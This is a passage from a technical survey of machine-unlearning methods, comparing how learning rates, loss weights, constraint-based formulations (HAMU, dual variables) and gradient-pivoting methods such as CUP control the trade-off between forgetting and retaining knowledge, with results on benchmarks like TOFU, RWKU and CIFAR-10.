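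Yüce and colleagues found a more gradual response to learning rate when they removed knowledge of ten public figures from Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. They used RWKU, a benchmark that also tests closely related facts the model should keep. They tried five learning rates for each of eight methods and reported the three best. For SatImp, which concentrates forgetting on selected tokens, raising the rate from $2.0\times10^{-6}$ to $3.0\times10^{-6}$ and then $4.5\times10^{-6}$ reduced word overlap on the forget set from 0.132 to 0.112 and 0.069. Overlap on the related facts fell from 0.617 to 0.566 and 0.533. Within that range, a developer could use the learning rate to control the trade-off between forgetting and retention.

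Among the reported learning rates, higher rates meant lower retention for seven of the eight methods, all except NPO. The effect of learning rate may look smoother than it was, because the two worst rates for each method are missing.

The exact loss weight can also matter little. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) makes a model forget everything outside one field, such as medicine. It trains the model to give nearly uniform predictions on text the model generated itself, while also training it on medical instructions. On Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, fell from 52.5% to zero. Average accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions fell only from 36.7% to 36.1%.

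Sasaki and colleagues report that both results stayed stable over a wide range of weights, for medicine and for mathematics. One likely reason is that the forgetting loss reaches a minimum when predictions are uniform, and 10,000 training steps leave plenty of time to approach it. The task also has a clear end point, since the model should forget everything outside the chosen field. This stability makes tuning easier, but it does not offer a choice of balance between forgetting and utility. One weight still did not suit every model, and they used 0.6 on the forgetting loss for three of their four models and 0.95 for the other.

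### Moving to another setup

A smooth response helps a developer who has already found the useful range of settings, but that range varies with the model and the data. When Yüce and colleagues tuned eight methods separately on TOFU and RWKU, five had learning rates 4 to 17 times lower on RWKU. The rate for gradient difference was $1.9\times10^{-5}$ on TOFU and $1.2\times10^{-6}$ on RWKU, while NPO's was $2.6\times10^{-5}$ on both.

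The evidence for those gaps is weaker than the comparison suggests. For the five methods, the researchers searched only rates up to $10^{-5}$ on RWKU, below all the rates they had chosen on TOFU. They set that limit after preliminary runs and after earlier work had found that some of these methods needed much lower rates on RWKU. The two benchmarks also used different models, schedules and numbers of passes, so the shift cannot be attributed to the data alone. Developers face the same practical problem whatever caused the shift, because a new task often changes several of these at once.

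Settings tuned for one forget-set size can work poorly at another. Yüce and colleagues tuned each method to make Llama-3.2-1B forget 20 TOFU authors, then used the same settings for 2 and 10 authors. Another language model graded the answers to reworded questions. The table gives the percentage reduction in the forget-set score, followed by the percentage loss on retained questions. JensUn uses bounded losses for both forgetting and retention. DPO trains the model to prefer refusals to its original answers. ATWU, the researchers' own method, learns which tokens to target.

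| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 14, 14 | 24, 16 | 38, 13 |
| DPO | 81, 8 | 44, 10 | 43, 11 |
| JensUn | 33, 4 | 100, 97 | 98, 15 |
| ATWU | 42, 12 | 59, 14 | 84, 6 |

Part of the pattern comes from measuring training length in passes through the data. Ten passes through the questions about 20 authors take about ten times as many steps as ten passes through those about two, so the model's weights change less on the smaller set. This could explain why gradient difference and ATWU caused less forgetting there. It does not explain why DPO caused more, or why JensUn destroyed nearly all retained knowledge at the middle size.

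A fixed loss weight transfers no better between models. Bu and colleagues applied gradient difference to five models on TOFU, using the same three retain weights for each. Each cell gives word overlap on the forgotten text, then on retained questions. Both are percentages and were 100 before unlearning.

| Model | Weight 0.9 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 81, 99 | 3, 31 | 0, 0 |
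| Falcon-1B | 4, 43 | 0, 31 | 0, 0 |
| GPT2-XL | 3, 38 | 0, 25 | 0, 0 |
| Llama2-7B | 81, 85 | 1, 32 | 0, 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 100, 100 | 95, 94 | 41, 52 |

Within each model, a lower retain weight causes more forgetting and more damage, as expected, but the same weight affects different models very differently. At 0.5, four models forgot nearly everything and lost more than two-thirds of their overlap on retained questions, while Mistral-7B barely changed. The researchers trained the two larger models through small added matrices instead of changing all the weights, which could account for some of the difference. It cannot explain the gap at 0.9 between Phi-1.5 and Falcon-1B, which are similar in size and had all their weights updated.

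### Differences between repeated runs

Some of these irregularities could be chance. Yüce and colleagues ran each final evaluation only once, partly because each cost about $180 in grading-model fees. JensUn's collapse at ten authors might not happen again with another random seed. Chew and colleagues also used one seed throughout, although the reversal they found between RMU and KL minimization was large.

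In the reasoning study, the selective method's repeated runs at $5\times10^{-6}$ varied enough to cover the results at both $3\times10^{-6}$ and $7\times10^{-6}$, so among the usable rates only $10^{-5}$ gave a distinguishable result. The study also gives a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 14 problems for the drop from 45 problems to 37. This interval reflects the choice of test questions but not differences between training runs.

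With one run at each of four learning rates, a developer may therefore be able to reliably distinguish only two levels of forgetting. Distinguishing more would take several runs at each rate and a larger test set, and the developer would have to repeat that work whenever the useful range of learning rates changed.

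## Stating the requirement as a constraint

Loss weights and learning rates affect the balance indirectly, so a developer has to find out by trial what each value does. A constraint is more direct. The developer sets a limit on one loss, and training makes the other loss as low as it can within that limit. This is the ε-constraint method, which dates from 1971, and unlearning offers two versions of it:

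$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_r\ \text{ subject to }\ \mathcal{L}_f\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_f\ \text{ subject to }\ \mathcal{L}_r\le\varepsilon .$$

In principle, both versions can reach balances that no choice of weight can. On the quarter-circle front $\mathcal{L}_f^2+\mathcal{L}_r^2=1$, which bulges away from the origin, every weight led to one of the two extremes. If the developer limits the forgetting loss to 0.71, the balanced model becomes the best one allowed, because every model with a lower retaining loss exceeds the limit.

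### Which loss to limit

The earlier example with a single number $x$ shows how the two versions differ. The original model is at $x=0$, complete forgetting is at $x=1$, and the forgetting loss is $(1-x)^2$. There are three forget sets, and forgetting each one does a different amount of damage.

| Retaining loss | With forgetting loss limited to 0.25 | With retaining loss limited to 25 |
|---|---|---|
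| $25x^2$ | $x=0.5$, retaining loss 6.25 | $x=1$, retaining loss 25 |
| $100x^2$ | $x=0.5$, retaining loss 25 | $x=0.5$, retaining loss 25 |
| $400x^2$ | $x=0.5$, retaining loss 100 | $x=0.25$, retaining loss 25 |

A fixed weight of 0.99 took these three models 80%, 50% and 20% of the way to complete forgetting. A limit on the forgetting loss takes all three exactly halfway, but the damage to utility then differs between the forget sets. A limit on the retaining loss holds that damage constant, but the amount of forgetting then ranges from a quarter to complete.

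Feng and colleagues limit the forgetting loss because they hold that forgetting is the legal priority. Entesari and colleagues instead limit the retaining loss. They point out that the original model's retaining loss is already low, so trying to reduce it further is unnecessary and can make the model overfit to the retain set. Any limit above that loss can also be met, because the original model already meets it. A limit on the forgetting loss may be impossible to meet, or possible only by ruining the model.

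### Limiting the forgetting loss

Feng and colleagues work with models that fill in the missing part of a picture. Their retaining loss is the distance between the new and original models' outputs on retain-set pictures. Their forgetting loss is the distance between the new model's output on forget-set pictures and the original model's output on random noise, which gives forgetting an end point.

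At each step, the method looks for a direction $g$ and then moves the parameters a short way along $-g$. It finds $g$ by solving a small quadratic problem:

$$\min_g\ \lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_r-g\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla\mathcal{L}_f\cdot g\ \ge\ \psi .$$

In words, the step should stay as close as possible to the one that lowers the retaining loss fastest, provided that the forgetting loss falls at a rate of at least $\psi$. The solution is

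$$g=\nabla\mathcal{L}_r+\lambda\nabla\mathcal{L}_f,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\psi-\nabla\mathcal{L}_r\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_f}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_f\rVert^2}\right).$$

This is a weighted sum of the two gradients, and the method recalculates the weight $\lambda$ at every step. Suppose both gradients have length 1, their dot product is −0.6 and $\psi=0.5$. Then $\lambda=1.1$, the forgetting loss falls at the required rate of 0.5, and the retaining loss still falls at a rate of 0.34. If the dot product later becomes 0.7, $\lambda$ drops to zero, because a step based only on the retaining loss already lowers the forgetting loss fast enough.

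The required rate $\psi$ depends on how far the forgetting loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ is from a chosen limit $\varepsilon$. The simplest version is $\psi=\beta(\mathcal{L}_f-\varepsilon)$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. While the loss is above the limit, $\psi$ is positive and forgetting must continue. Below the limit, $\psi$ is negative, so the loss may rise again if that improves results on the retained pictures.

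A developer doesn't know at first which values of $\varepsilon$ make sense, so the method's first phase finds the range. It minimizes the forgetting loss and, among the models that reach that minimum, looks for the one with the lowest retaining loss. This model gives the strongest setting. The method then swaps the two losses and repeats the search to find the mildest setting. In the second phase, the developer picks a value of $\varepsilon$ between the forgetting losses of those two models.

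The researchers tested three kinds of model on pictures from 200 ImageNet classes, with the center of each picture cut out. Half of the classes were to be forgotten. Each cell in the table gives two Fréchet inception distances (FIDs), which are lower when generated pictures are closer to real ones. The first is for the forget set and should be high, and the second is for the retain set and should be low. The percentages show how far $\varepsilon$ had moved from the strongest setting toward the mildest.

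| Setting | Masked autoencoder | VQ-GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16, 15 | 22, 18 | 82, 82 |
| Strongest | 155, 68 | 139, 26 | 165, 95 |
| 25% | 85, 59 | 131, 25 | 138, 84 |
| 50% | 58, 51 | 123, 23 | 119, 71 |
| 75% | 43, 32 | 117, 21 | 104, 64 |
| Mildest | 31, 26 | 109, 20 | 90, 53 |

The response is monotonic in all three columns, unlike the response to RMU's constant. The strongest setting also beat a weighted sum of similar losses on both measures for all three models. On VQ-GAN, the weighted sum scored 103 on the forget set and 38 on the retain set.

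However, equal steps in $\varepsilon$ did not change the images by equal amounts. On the masked autoencoder, the first quarter of the range accounts for 56% of the total change in forget-set FID and the last quarter for 9%. On VQ-GAN, the four quarters contribute nearly equally. A developer who asked for "50%" would therefore get the middle of the FID range on VQ-GAN but a point much nearer the mild end on the masked autoencoder.

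The range can also be narrow. With VQ-GAN, even the mildest setting raised the forget-set FID from 22 to 109. In theory this is acceptable, because the mildest setting forgets as much as possible without raising the retaining loss, and a model that forgot less would do worse on the forgetting loss and no better on the retaining loss. But it leaves no setting for someone who wants only slight forgetting.

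The method does not rely heavily on the original retained data. Replacing all the retain-set pictures with pictures from other ImageNet classes raised the retain-set FID at the strongest setting from 26 to 30 on VQ-GAN and left it at 68 on the masked autoencoder.

Feng and colleagues prove that each value of $\varepsilon$ in the range gives a Pareto optimal model, but the proof assumes that both losses are convex near the solution. They acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker without convexity. The method may then find a model that another model beats on one loss and equals on the other, or only a point where no small step improves both losses.

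### Limiting the loss of utility

Entesari and colleagues let the developer choose a percentage. If $\theta_0$ is the original model, the limit is

$$\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)\ \le\ \varepsilon=(1+\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta_0),$$

so $\alpha=0.1$ allows the retaining loss to rise by 10%.

They enforce the limit with a dual variable $\lambda$, which is a weight on the retaining loss that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. The model takes a step to reduce $\mathcal{L}_f+\lambda(\mathcal{L}_r-\varepsilon)$, and then $\lambda$ changes according to

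$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda(\mathcal{L}_r-\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\eta_\lambda$ is a separate learning rate.

Suppose the original retaining loss is 0.30, the limit is 0.33 and $\eta_\lambda=2$. If the loss rises to 0.43, $\lambda$ increases by 0.2 and the next step gives the retaining loss more weight. If the loss is 0.28, $\lambda$ falls by 0.1. After enough steps below the limit, $\lambda$ reaches zero and the retain set has no effect on the updates until the loss exceeds the limit again. Because $\lambda$ changes gradually, the loss can overshoot before the correction takes effect. To give $\lambda$ a better start, the algorithm first trains for a few epochs with a fixed value.

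At a solution that just meets the limit, the dual variable $\lambda$ is the rate at which the forgetting loss would fall if the developer allowed more retaining loss. The developer sets the limit and training determines $\lambda$, whereas a fixed weight would set this rate in advance and leave the resulting retaining loss unknown.

But at any given $\lambda$, the model is still minimizing a weighted sum. This is probably why some of Degrave and Korshunova's runs never met their limit on a front that bulges away from the origin. Entesari and colleagues prove that their approach finds the constrained optimum if both losses are convex functions of the model's predictions. They concede that the proof may not hold for a real network because its losses are not convex in its parameters. They rely on large models being flexible enough to come close.

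Their forgetting loss also has a value the developer can interpret. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score. The loss is the squared gap between the highest score and the average score, so it is zero only when all tokens are equally likely. A small gap limits how probable any one token can be. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a gap of 5 means that no token has a probability above about 0.15%, while a gap of 10 allows up to 18%.

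On TOFU, the method usually preserved utility while making the model forget a great deal. When Llama 3.2 3B had to forget 20 authors, its utility score went from 0.660 to 0.680 and its forgetting score from 0.083 to 0.914, on scales from 0 to 1. The retrained model's forgetting score was 0.694. The unlearned model exceeded it because the method minimizes the forgetting loss, and the chosen limit doesn't stop it at the retrained model's level. The unlearned model also gave less fluent answers about the forgotten authors, which someone could use to work out what the developer had removed. The competing methods all used a weight of one with little tuning, so the results don't show how they would perform with a well-chosen weight.

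### Limits on single steps and separate concepts

*Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* limits how much each step may raise the retaining loss. At step $t$ the developer allows a rise of at most $\varepsilon_t$ per unit of learning rate, and within this tolerance the step lowers the forgetting loss as much as it can. The step combines the gradients as $\nabla\mathcal{L}_f+\lambda\nabla\mathcal{L}_r$, with

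$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{-\nabla\mathcal{L}_f\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_r-\varepsilon_t}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_r\rVert^2}\right).$$

If both gradients have length 1 and their dot product is −0.6, zero tolerance gives $\lambda=0.6$, which removes the whole conflicting part of the forgetting gradient. Researchers call this gradient surgery. A tolerance of 0.2 gives $\lambda=0.4$ and leaves a third of that part in place. At zero tolerance, unlearning stops if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

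Calculating $\lambda$ this way requires computing both gradients separately. The implicit version instead adjusts $\lambda$ based on the retaining loss, raising it when the loss has risen by more than the tolerance and lowering it otherwise. In a test on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the implicit version took 17% longer than a weighted sum, while explicit surgery took 76% longer. It averaged 98.4 over four measures, compared with 96.6 for the weighted sum, 98.1 for explicit surgery and 98.7 for retraining.

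The total rise in retaining loss is at most roughly the sum, over all steps, of the tolerance times the learning rate. For example, a tolerance of 0.5 and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ allow a rise of about 0.05 over 1,000 steps and 0.1 over 2,000. The limit on total damage therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as the tolerance.

Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, give each unwanted concept a limit of its own. If $q$ is the distribution of pictures that the original model generates and $q_i$ is the distribution for unwanted concept $i$, one of their three formulations is

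$$\min_p\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q_i)\ge b_i\ \text{ for every } i .$$

The new model's distribution $p$ stays as close as possible to the original while keeping a distance of at least $b_i$ from each concept $i$. The dual variables then determine how strongly to push $p$ away from each concept. In experiments, this achieved the same degree of unlearning as weighting the concepts equally, but changed the original model less.

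The constraints are not convex, but Khalafi and colleagues prove that the dual approach still finds the optimum. Their proof concerns probability distributions in general, so a network that can't represent the best distribution may fall short of it. The limits are also hard to interpret. If $b_i=3$, the new model's pictures are, on a geometric average, at least 20 times as likely under that model as under the unwanted concept's distribution. A developer can't work out from this how many pictures will still show the concept. The formulation also affects neighboring concepts. In a toy example with three clusters of points, the formulation above pushed the retained clusters away from the forgotten one, while a limit on the likelihood of the unwanted concept did not.

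### HAMU and the hardness of a request

*How Hard Can It Be?* also works step by step, and it adds a test for whether the next step of forgetting must reduce utility. Its algorithm, hardness-aware multi-objective unlearning (HAMU), uses the ordinary prediction loss on both sets, with gradient $g_f$ on the forget set and $g_r$ on the retain set. As with gradient ascent, the two goals conflict when these gradients point in similar directions.

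The developer chooses a demand $Q$, the least amount by which each step should raise the forget-set loss. A radius $R$ limits the length of the step so that a linear approximation stays accurate. The parameter change $\Delta$ solves

$$\min_\Delta\ g_r\cdot\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_f\cdot\Delta\ge Q,\quad \lVert\Delta\rVert\le R .$$

A solution exists only if $Q\le R\lVert g_f\rVert$, since no step of length $R$ can raise the forget-set loss by more than that.

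The hardness measure is the dot product $\kappa=g_r\cdot g_f$, and HAMU compares it with two thresholds. The first is

$$\kappa_1=-\frac{Q\lVert g_r\rVert}{R}.$$

If $\kappa\le\kappa_1$, the request is easy. A full-length step that considers only the retain set already raises the forget-set loss by $Q$ or more, so HAMU takes that step. Otherwise it moves just far enough along $g_f$ to meet the demand. It uses the rest of the permitted length to lower the retaining loss along $g_{r\perp}$, the part of the retain gradient at right angles to $g_f$. The retaining loss then changes by

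$$\frac{\kappa Q}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}-\lVert g_{r\perp}\rVert\sqrt{R^2-\frac{Q^2}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}} .$$

The first term is the damage from moving along $g_f$, and the second is the improvement that the remaining movement can achieve.

Suppose both gradients have length 1, $\kappa=0.6$ and $R=1$. The component of $g_r$ perpendicular to $g_f$ has length $\sqrt{1-0.36}=0.8$. With $Q=0.5$, the retaining loss changes by $0.3-0.8\sqrt{0.75}$, or about −0.39, so the model forgets and improves on the retain set in the same step. With $Q=0.9$, the change is $0.54-0.8\sqrt{0.19}$, or about +0.19.

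| Demand $Q$ | Change in retaining loss | Second threshold $\kappa_2$ | Decision at $\kappa=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 1.00 | continue |
| 0.5 | −0.39 | 0.87 | continue |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 | continue (break-even) |
| 0.9 | +0.19 | 0.44 | stop |
| 1.0 | +0.60 | 0 | stop |

The second threshold marks the break-even point:

$$\kappa_2=\lVert g_r\rVert\sqrt{\lVert g_f\rVert^2-\frac{Q^2}{R^2}} .$$

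If $\kappa>\kappa_2$, no permitted step can meet the demand without raising the retaining loss, and HAMU stops. Equivalently, the largest demand that a permitted step can meet without raising that loss is $R\lVert g_f\rVert\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. In the example this is 0.8.

A radius of 1 is far too large for a real network, so HAMU sets $R$ to the learning rate $\eta$ times the length of the retain gradient and shortens gradients longer than 1. The developer chooses $Q$ as a fraction of $\eta$, usually half.

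As intended, the hardness measure $\kappa$ rose with the overlap between the forget and retain sets. In the image classifier experiments, the forget sets ranged from a single class to a random sample of all classes, which closely resembles the retain set, and the correlation between overlap and $\kappa$ was 0.99. On Llama-2-7B, average hardness rose from 0.00040 to 0.00061 when the retain set included paraphrases of the answers to be forgotten.

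Hardness also increases during unlearning, so a request can start below the second threshold and cross it later. In a long run on a half-mixed forget set, the stopping rule triggered slightly after the model began to get worse on the retain set, so the researchers suggest stopping a little before the threshold. $\kappa$ also fluctuates from batch to batch, so they recommend averaging it or waiting until it has crossed the threshold several times.

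Without the stopping rule, HAMU guarantees a rise of about $Q$ per step, whatever the damage, as long as the approximation holds and the demand is feasible. The rule avoids that damage but may stop HAMU before the model has forgotten enough, and the developer does not know in advance how many steps HAMU will take before it stops. The rule is also based on only one small step, so it cannot rule out a better model further away.

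### How closely results follow the request

HAMU offers the best evidence so far that a developer can set the amount of forgetting with a number. In tests of ResNet-20, a small network, on CIFAR-10, the rise in forget-set loss was almost exactly proportional to $Q$. A straight line through the origin fit the results with $R^2=0.999$, where 1 is a perfect fit. (This $R^2$ is unrelated to the step radius.) HAMU-U, which demands an improvement $U$ in the retaining loss and maximizes forgetting, showed the same relationship between $U$ and the improvement obtained.

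Both results depended on dividing the demand among the network's layers, with larger shares for layers where both gradients were large. With a single demand for the whole network, small values of $Q$ lowered the forget-set loss, the opposite of what the developer had asked for.

The straight line also shows only that forgetting is proportional to $Q$. The developer still needs at least one run to learn how much forgetting a given $Q$ produces, and this amount depends heavily on other settings. The table shows the results of HAMU's image test when only the batch size changed.

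| Batch size | Rise in forget-set loss | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Retain-set accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 72.7 |
| 512 | 2.65 | 18.1 | 88.8 |
| 2,048 | 0.48 | 58.8 | 86.2 |

Cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 128 gives about 16 times as many steps per pass through the data, but the forget-set loss rose 31 times as much. A calibration therefore holds only for one setup, and the evidence for the proportionality comes from one small classifier. A later section describes the kind of set-point test that could show whether it holds for language models.

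### Where the control breaks down

Every method in this section constrains a loss, but developers care about answers, images and accuracy. *How Hard Can It Be?* reports both kinds of measure for Llama-2-7B on the task of forgetting 400 TOFU questions. HAMU-Q is the version that requires the forget-set loss to rise.

| Model | Rise in forget-set loss | Forget-set token accuracy (%) | Retain-set token accuracy (%) | Utility score |
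|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 90.7 | 92.4 | 0.779 |
| HAMU-Q | 2.1 | 75.4 | 97.6 | 0.907 |
| HAMU-U | 4.4 | 66.3 | 93.1 | 0.788 |
| Gradient difference | 11.3 | 48.5 | 76.9 | 0.188 |

Under HAMU-Q, the geometric mean probability of the correct tokens fell by a factor of about eight, but the model still predicted three-quarters of them correctly. A few tokens with very low probabilities can raise the average loss a lot even when the model still predicts most of the answer.

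The table also shows that constraining a quantity doesn't give it priority. HAMU-Q constrains forgetting, but it forgot less than HAMU-U. A constraint enforces only the minimum the developer set, and once that is met, the optimizer works on reducing the other loss. A developer who constrains the forgetting loss because the law requires erasure must therefore set the limit at the full level the law requires.

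A limit on the retaining loss can fail to protect utility in the same way. When Entesari and colleagues had Llama 2 7B forget the MUSE news articles, word overlap between its answers to retained questions and the correct answers fell from 0.555 to 0.397, lower than with any of the four other methods tested. With Llama 2 13B, overlap rose from 0.430 to 0.452. The limit applies to how well the model predicts retain-set text during training, not to how well it answers questions. Training may also have failed to meet the limit, since using dual variables doesn't guarantee that a non-convex network will satisfy it.

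In Feng and colleagues' diffusion model, the retained pictures had a better FID than the original model's at the three mildest settings. The retaining loss could not reflect this improvement, because it penalizes any departure from the original model's output. Here the gap between the loss and the measure favored the developer.

A developer could narrow this gap by replacing the retaining loss with measured accuracy in the dual update, which needs only the value of the constrained quantity and not its gradient. Training would have to pause regularly to test the model, and the model might overfit to those tests.

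HAMU's guarantee depends on a linear approximation. The researchers estimate its relative error at no more than half the learning rate times the largest curvature of the loss. Since this curvature is usually below 200 for networks on datasets such as CIFAR-10, a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ gives an error under 1%. The estimate did not hold for Llama-2-7B, where HAMU-U at that learning rate raised the retaining loss slightly although every step was supposed to lower it. A lower learning rate fixed the problem but also reduced the demand, because the researchers set $U$ to a fixed fraction of the learning rate.

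Using AdamW weakens the guarantee further. HAMU calculates a step that meets the requirement, but AdamW's averaging and rescaling turn it into a different step that may not meet it. AdamW was still worthwhile in HAMU's experiments, because one pass with it achieved more forgetting and better retention than five passes with plain gradient descent.

A developer may not know which limits are achievable. Feng and colleagues need two preliminary searches to find the achievable range, and must repeat them for each new forget set. Khalafi and colleagues assume that some distribution meets all the limits, which they consider easy to satisfy when each concept is narrow. HAMU can check a demand against the first batch by computing two gradients, but the result holds only for that step. A limit on utility loss is always achievable because the developer can leave the model unchanged, but the developer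 must finish the run to learn how much the model has forgotten.

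## Rotating the update direction between forgetting and retention

A developer can choose the direction of each training step instead of limiting a loss. In Hwang and Lim's Controllable Unlearning by Pivoting Gradient (CUP), a setting between 0 and 1 picks the direction from those that should harm neither the forgetting loss nor the retention loss.

To first order, a step of $-\eta g$ changes each loss by $-\eta$ times the dot product of $g$ and that loss's gradient, so it harms neither loss if

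$$g\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_f\ge 0\quad\text{and}\quad g\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_r\ge 0 .$$

Many directions usually meet both conditions. Earlier methods pick one of them by a fixed rule.

### Projection methods

The best-known rule is PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, designed for networks that learn several tasks. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each one the part that points against the other. The forgetting gradient becomes

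$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_f-\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_f\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_r}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_r\rVert^2}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_r ,$$

which is at right angles to the retaining gradient. PCGrad treats the retaining gradient the same way and adds the two results.

Suppose the forgetting gradient is $(1,0)$ and the retaining gradient is $(-0.6,0.8)$. PCGrad's projection turns them into $(0.64,0.48)$ and $(0,0.8)$, which add up to $(0.64,1.28)$, or 1.6 times the plain sum, $(0.4,0.8)$. Projection changes the direction of the sum only when the gradients differ in length. If the forgetting gradient is $(3,0)$ instead, the plain sum raises the retaining loss by 0.8 per unit of learning rate, while PCGrad lowers it by 0.64.

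Kurin and colleagues prove that PCGrad is equivalent to changing the loss weights at every step. The gradients determine those weights, so the developer cannot choose the compromise.

UPGrad, the rule that improved on a weighted sum in the image-classifier tests by Khosrowshahli and colleagues, is similar. It projects each gradient onto the set of harmless directions and averages the results, which gives half of PCGrad's step when two losses conflict. UPGrad also improved results with a forgetting loss that pulled predictions toward the model's average prediction on held-out data, reducing the average gap to the retrained model from 2.7 to 2.2 points when forgetting a tenth of the data and from 9.5 to 9.2 when forgetting half. Khosrowshahli and colleagues leave finding several points on the Pareto front to future work.

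Some methods for language models protect only retention. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects the forgetting gradient and leaves the retaining gradient unchanged, as gradient surgery with zero tolerance does, but it projects separately for each module of the network. The paper also proposes SAGO, which works on individual parameters, using the retaining gradient where the two gradients have opposite signs and the forgetting gradient elsewhere.

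The table shows their results on WMDP's biology questions, where the target accuracy is 25%, and on MMLU, a general exam. The basic method combines a retention loss with SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with the original.

| Model | Biology questions (%) | General exam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 59.8 |
| Basic method | 26.1 | 26.7 |
| With projection | 28.7 | 56.4 |
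| With SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 |

Projection restored general knowledge to a model that had lost nearly all of it, though the model then forgot slightly less of what it was meant to forget. But a rule that protects only retention can work against forgetting. In the two-parameter example, SAGO gives the direction $(-0.6,0)$, which raises the forgetting loss.

### How CUP chooses a direction

CUP starts with the gradient of the weighted total loss, $\nabla\mathcal{L}$, and computes two directions from it, called anchors:

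$$g_{\text{eff}}=\nabla\mathcal{L}-\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_r}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_r\rVert^2}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_r,\qquad g_{\text{fid}}=\nabla\mathcal{L}-\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_f}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_f\rVert^2}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_f .$$

The efficacy anchor $g_{\text{eff}}$ is orthogonal to the retaining gradient, so to first order it affects forgetting without changing the retaining loss. The fidelity anchor $g_{\text{fid}}$ is orthogonal to the forgetting gradient, so to first order it affects retention without changing the forgetting loss. Every direction between the two anchors meets both conditions for harmlessness.

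With both loss weights set to one, the anchors in the example are $(0.64,0.48)$ and $(0,0.8)$, the same two vectors that PCGrad adds. Other positive weights change the anchors' lengths but not their directions.

Hwang and Lim took the anchors from their own *Dual Cone Gradient Descent for Training Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024), which is about networks that solve differential equations. That work offers three fixed ways to choose a direction between the anchors. CUP lets the developer choose it with a number $\gamma$, the unlearning intensity. If $\phi$ is the angle between the anchors, the direction is

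$$g_\gamma=\cos(\gamma\phi)\,\frac{g_{\text{fid}}}{\lVert g_{\text{fid}}\rVert}+\sin(\gamma\phi)\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_f}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_f\rVert} .$$

At $\gamma=0$, the update direction is that of the fidelity anchor. As $\gamma$ rises, it rotates toward the forgetting gradient, reaching the direction of the efficacy anchor at $\gamma=1$. One passage of the paper reverses this scale, but in both the equations and the experiments, higher values favor forgetting.

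The direction $g_\gamma$ has length 1, so CUP multiplies it by the length of the total gradient before taking the step. In the example, the anchors are 53° apart and the total gradient has length 0.894. The table shows how much each loss falls, to first order, per unit of learning rate.

| $\gamma$ | Direction $g_\gamma$ | Fall in forgetting loss | Fall in retaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0,\ 1)$ | 0 | 0.72 |
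| 0.5 | $(0.45,\ 0.89)$ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ | 0.72 | 0 |

At $\gamma=0.5$, CUP takes exactly the same step as the plain sum, because the two gradients have the same length.

### Results on images

Hwang and Lim begin with a toy problem in which a network with 16 neurons sorts 2,000 points into five clusters and must forget one of them. Gradient ascent drastically shifted the boundaries of the other clusters, and a weighted sum preserved them better. Hwang and Lim ran CUP only at $\gamma=0.7$ and the weighted sum only with equal weights, so the example illustrates over-forgetting but doesn't test control.

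In the main tests, an image classifier had to forget one of ten classes, either in CIFAR-10 or in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Every method ran for five epochs with 20 combinations of settings. For CUP, these combined two learning rates with ten values of $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.9. The researchers measured accuracy on the retain set, error on the forget set, accuracy on new images, and the result of a membership inference attack. They calculated the distance between these four scores and the retrained model's. The table gives the smallest distance each method reached, averaged over the ten classes. SalUn updates only selected parameters.

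| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 11.12 | 29.57 |
| Weighted sum | 8.83 | 26.32 |
| SalUn | 6.74 | 27.05 |
| CUP | 4.34 | 19.39 |

CUP came closest on both datasets. It also came closest when the CIFAR-10 classifier had to forget a random tenth of its training data, with a distance of 6.11 compared with 8.38 for the next-best method. Its steps take about as long as those of a weighted sum.

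The SVHN average obscures large differences between classes, with a standard deviation of 27.69. CUP's distance was below 3.5 for six of the ten classes but 75.13 for class 1. Even with the best of the 20 settings, the model recognized 59% of the class 1 images it should have forgotten. The weighted sum did about as badly on that class, at 75.16, so the difficulty isn't specific to CUP. A developer who had tested the settings on an easy class would have greatly overestimated how well they work on class 1.

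Choosing the best of 20 settings this way also requires a retrained model for comparison, so the results show that a good setting exists but don't show that a developer could find it without retraining.

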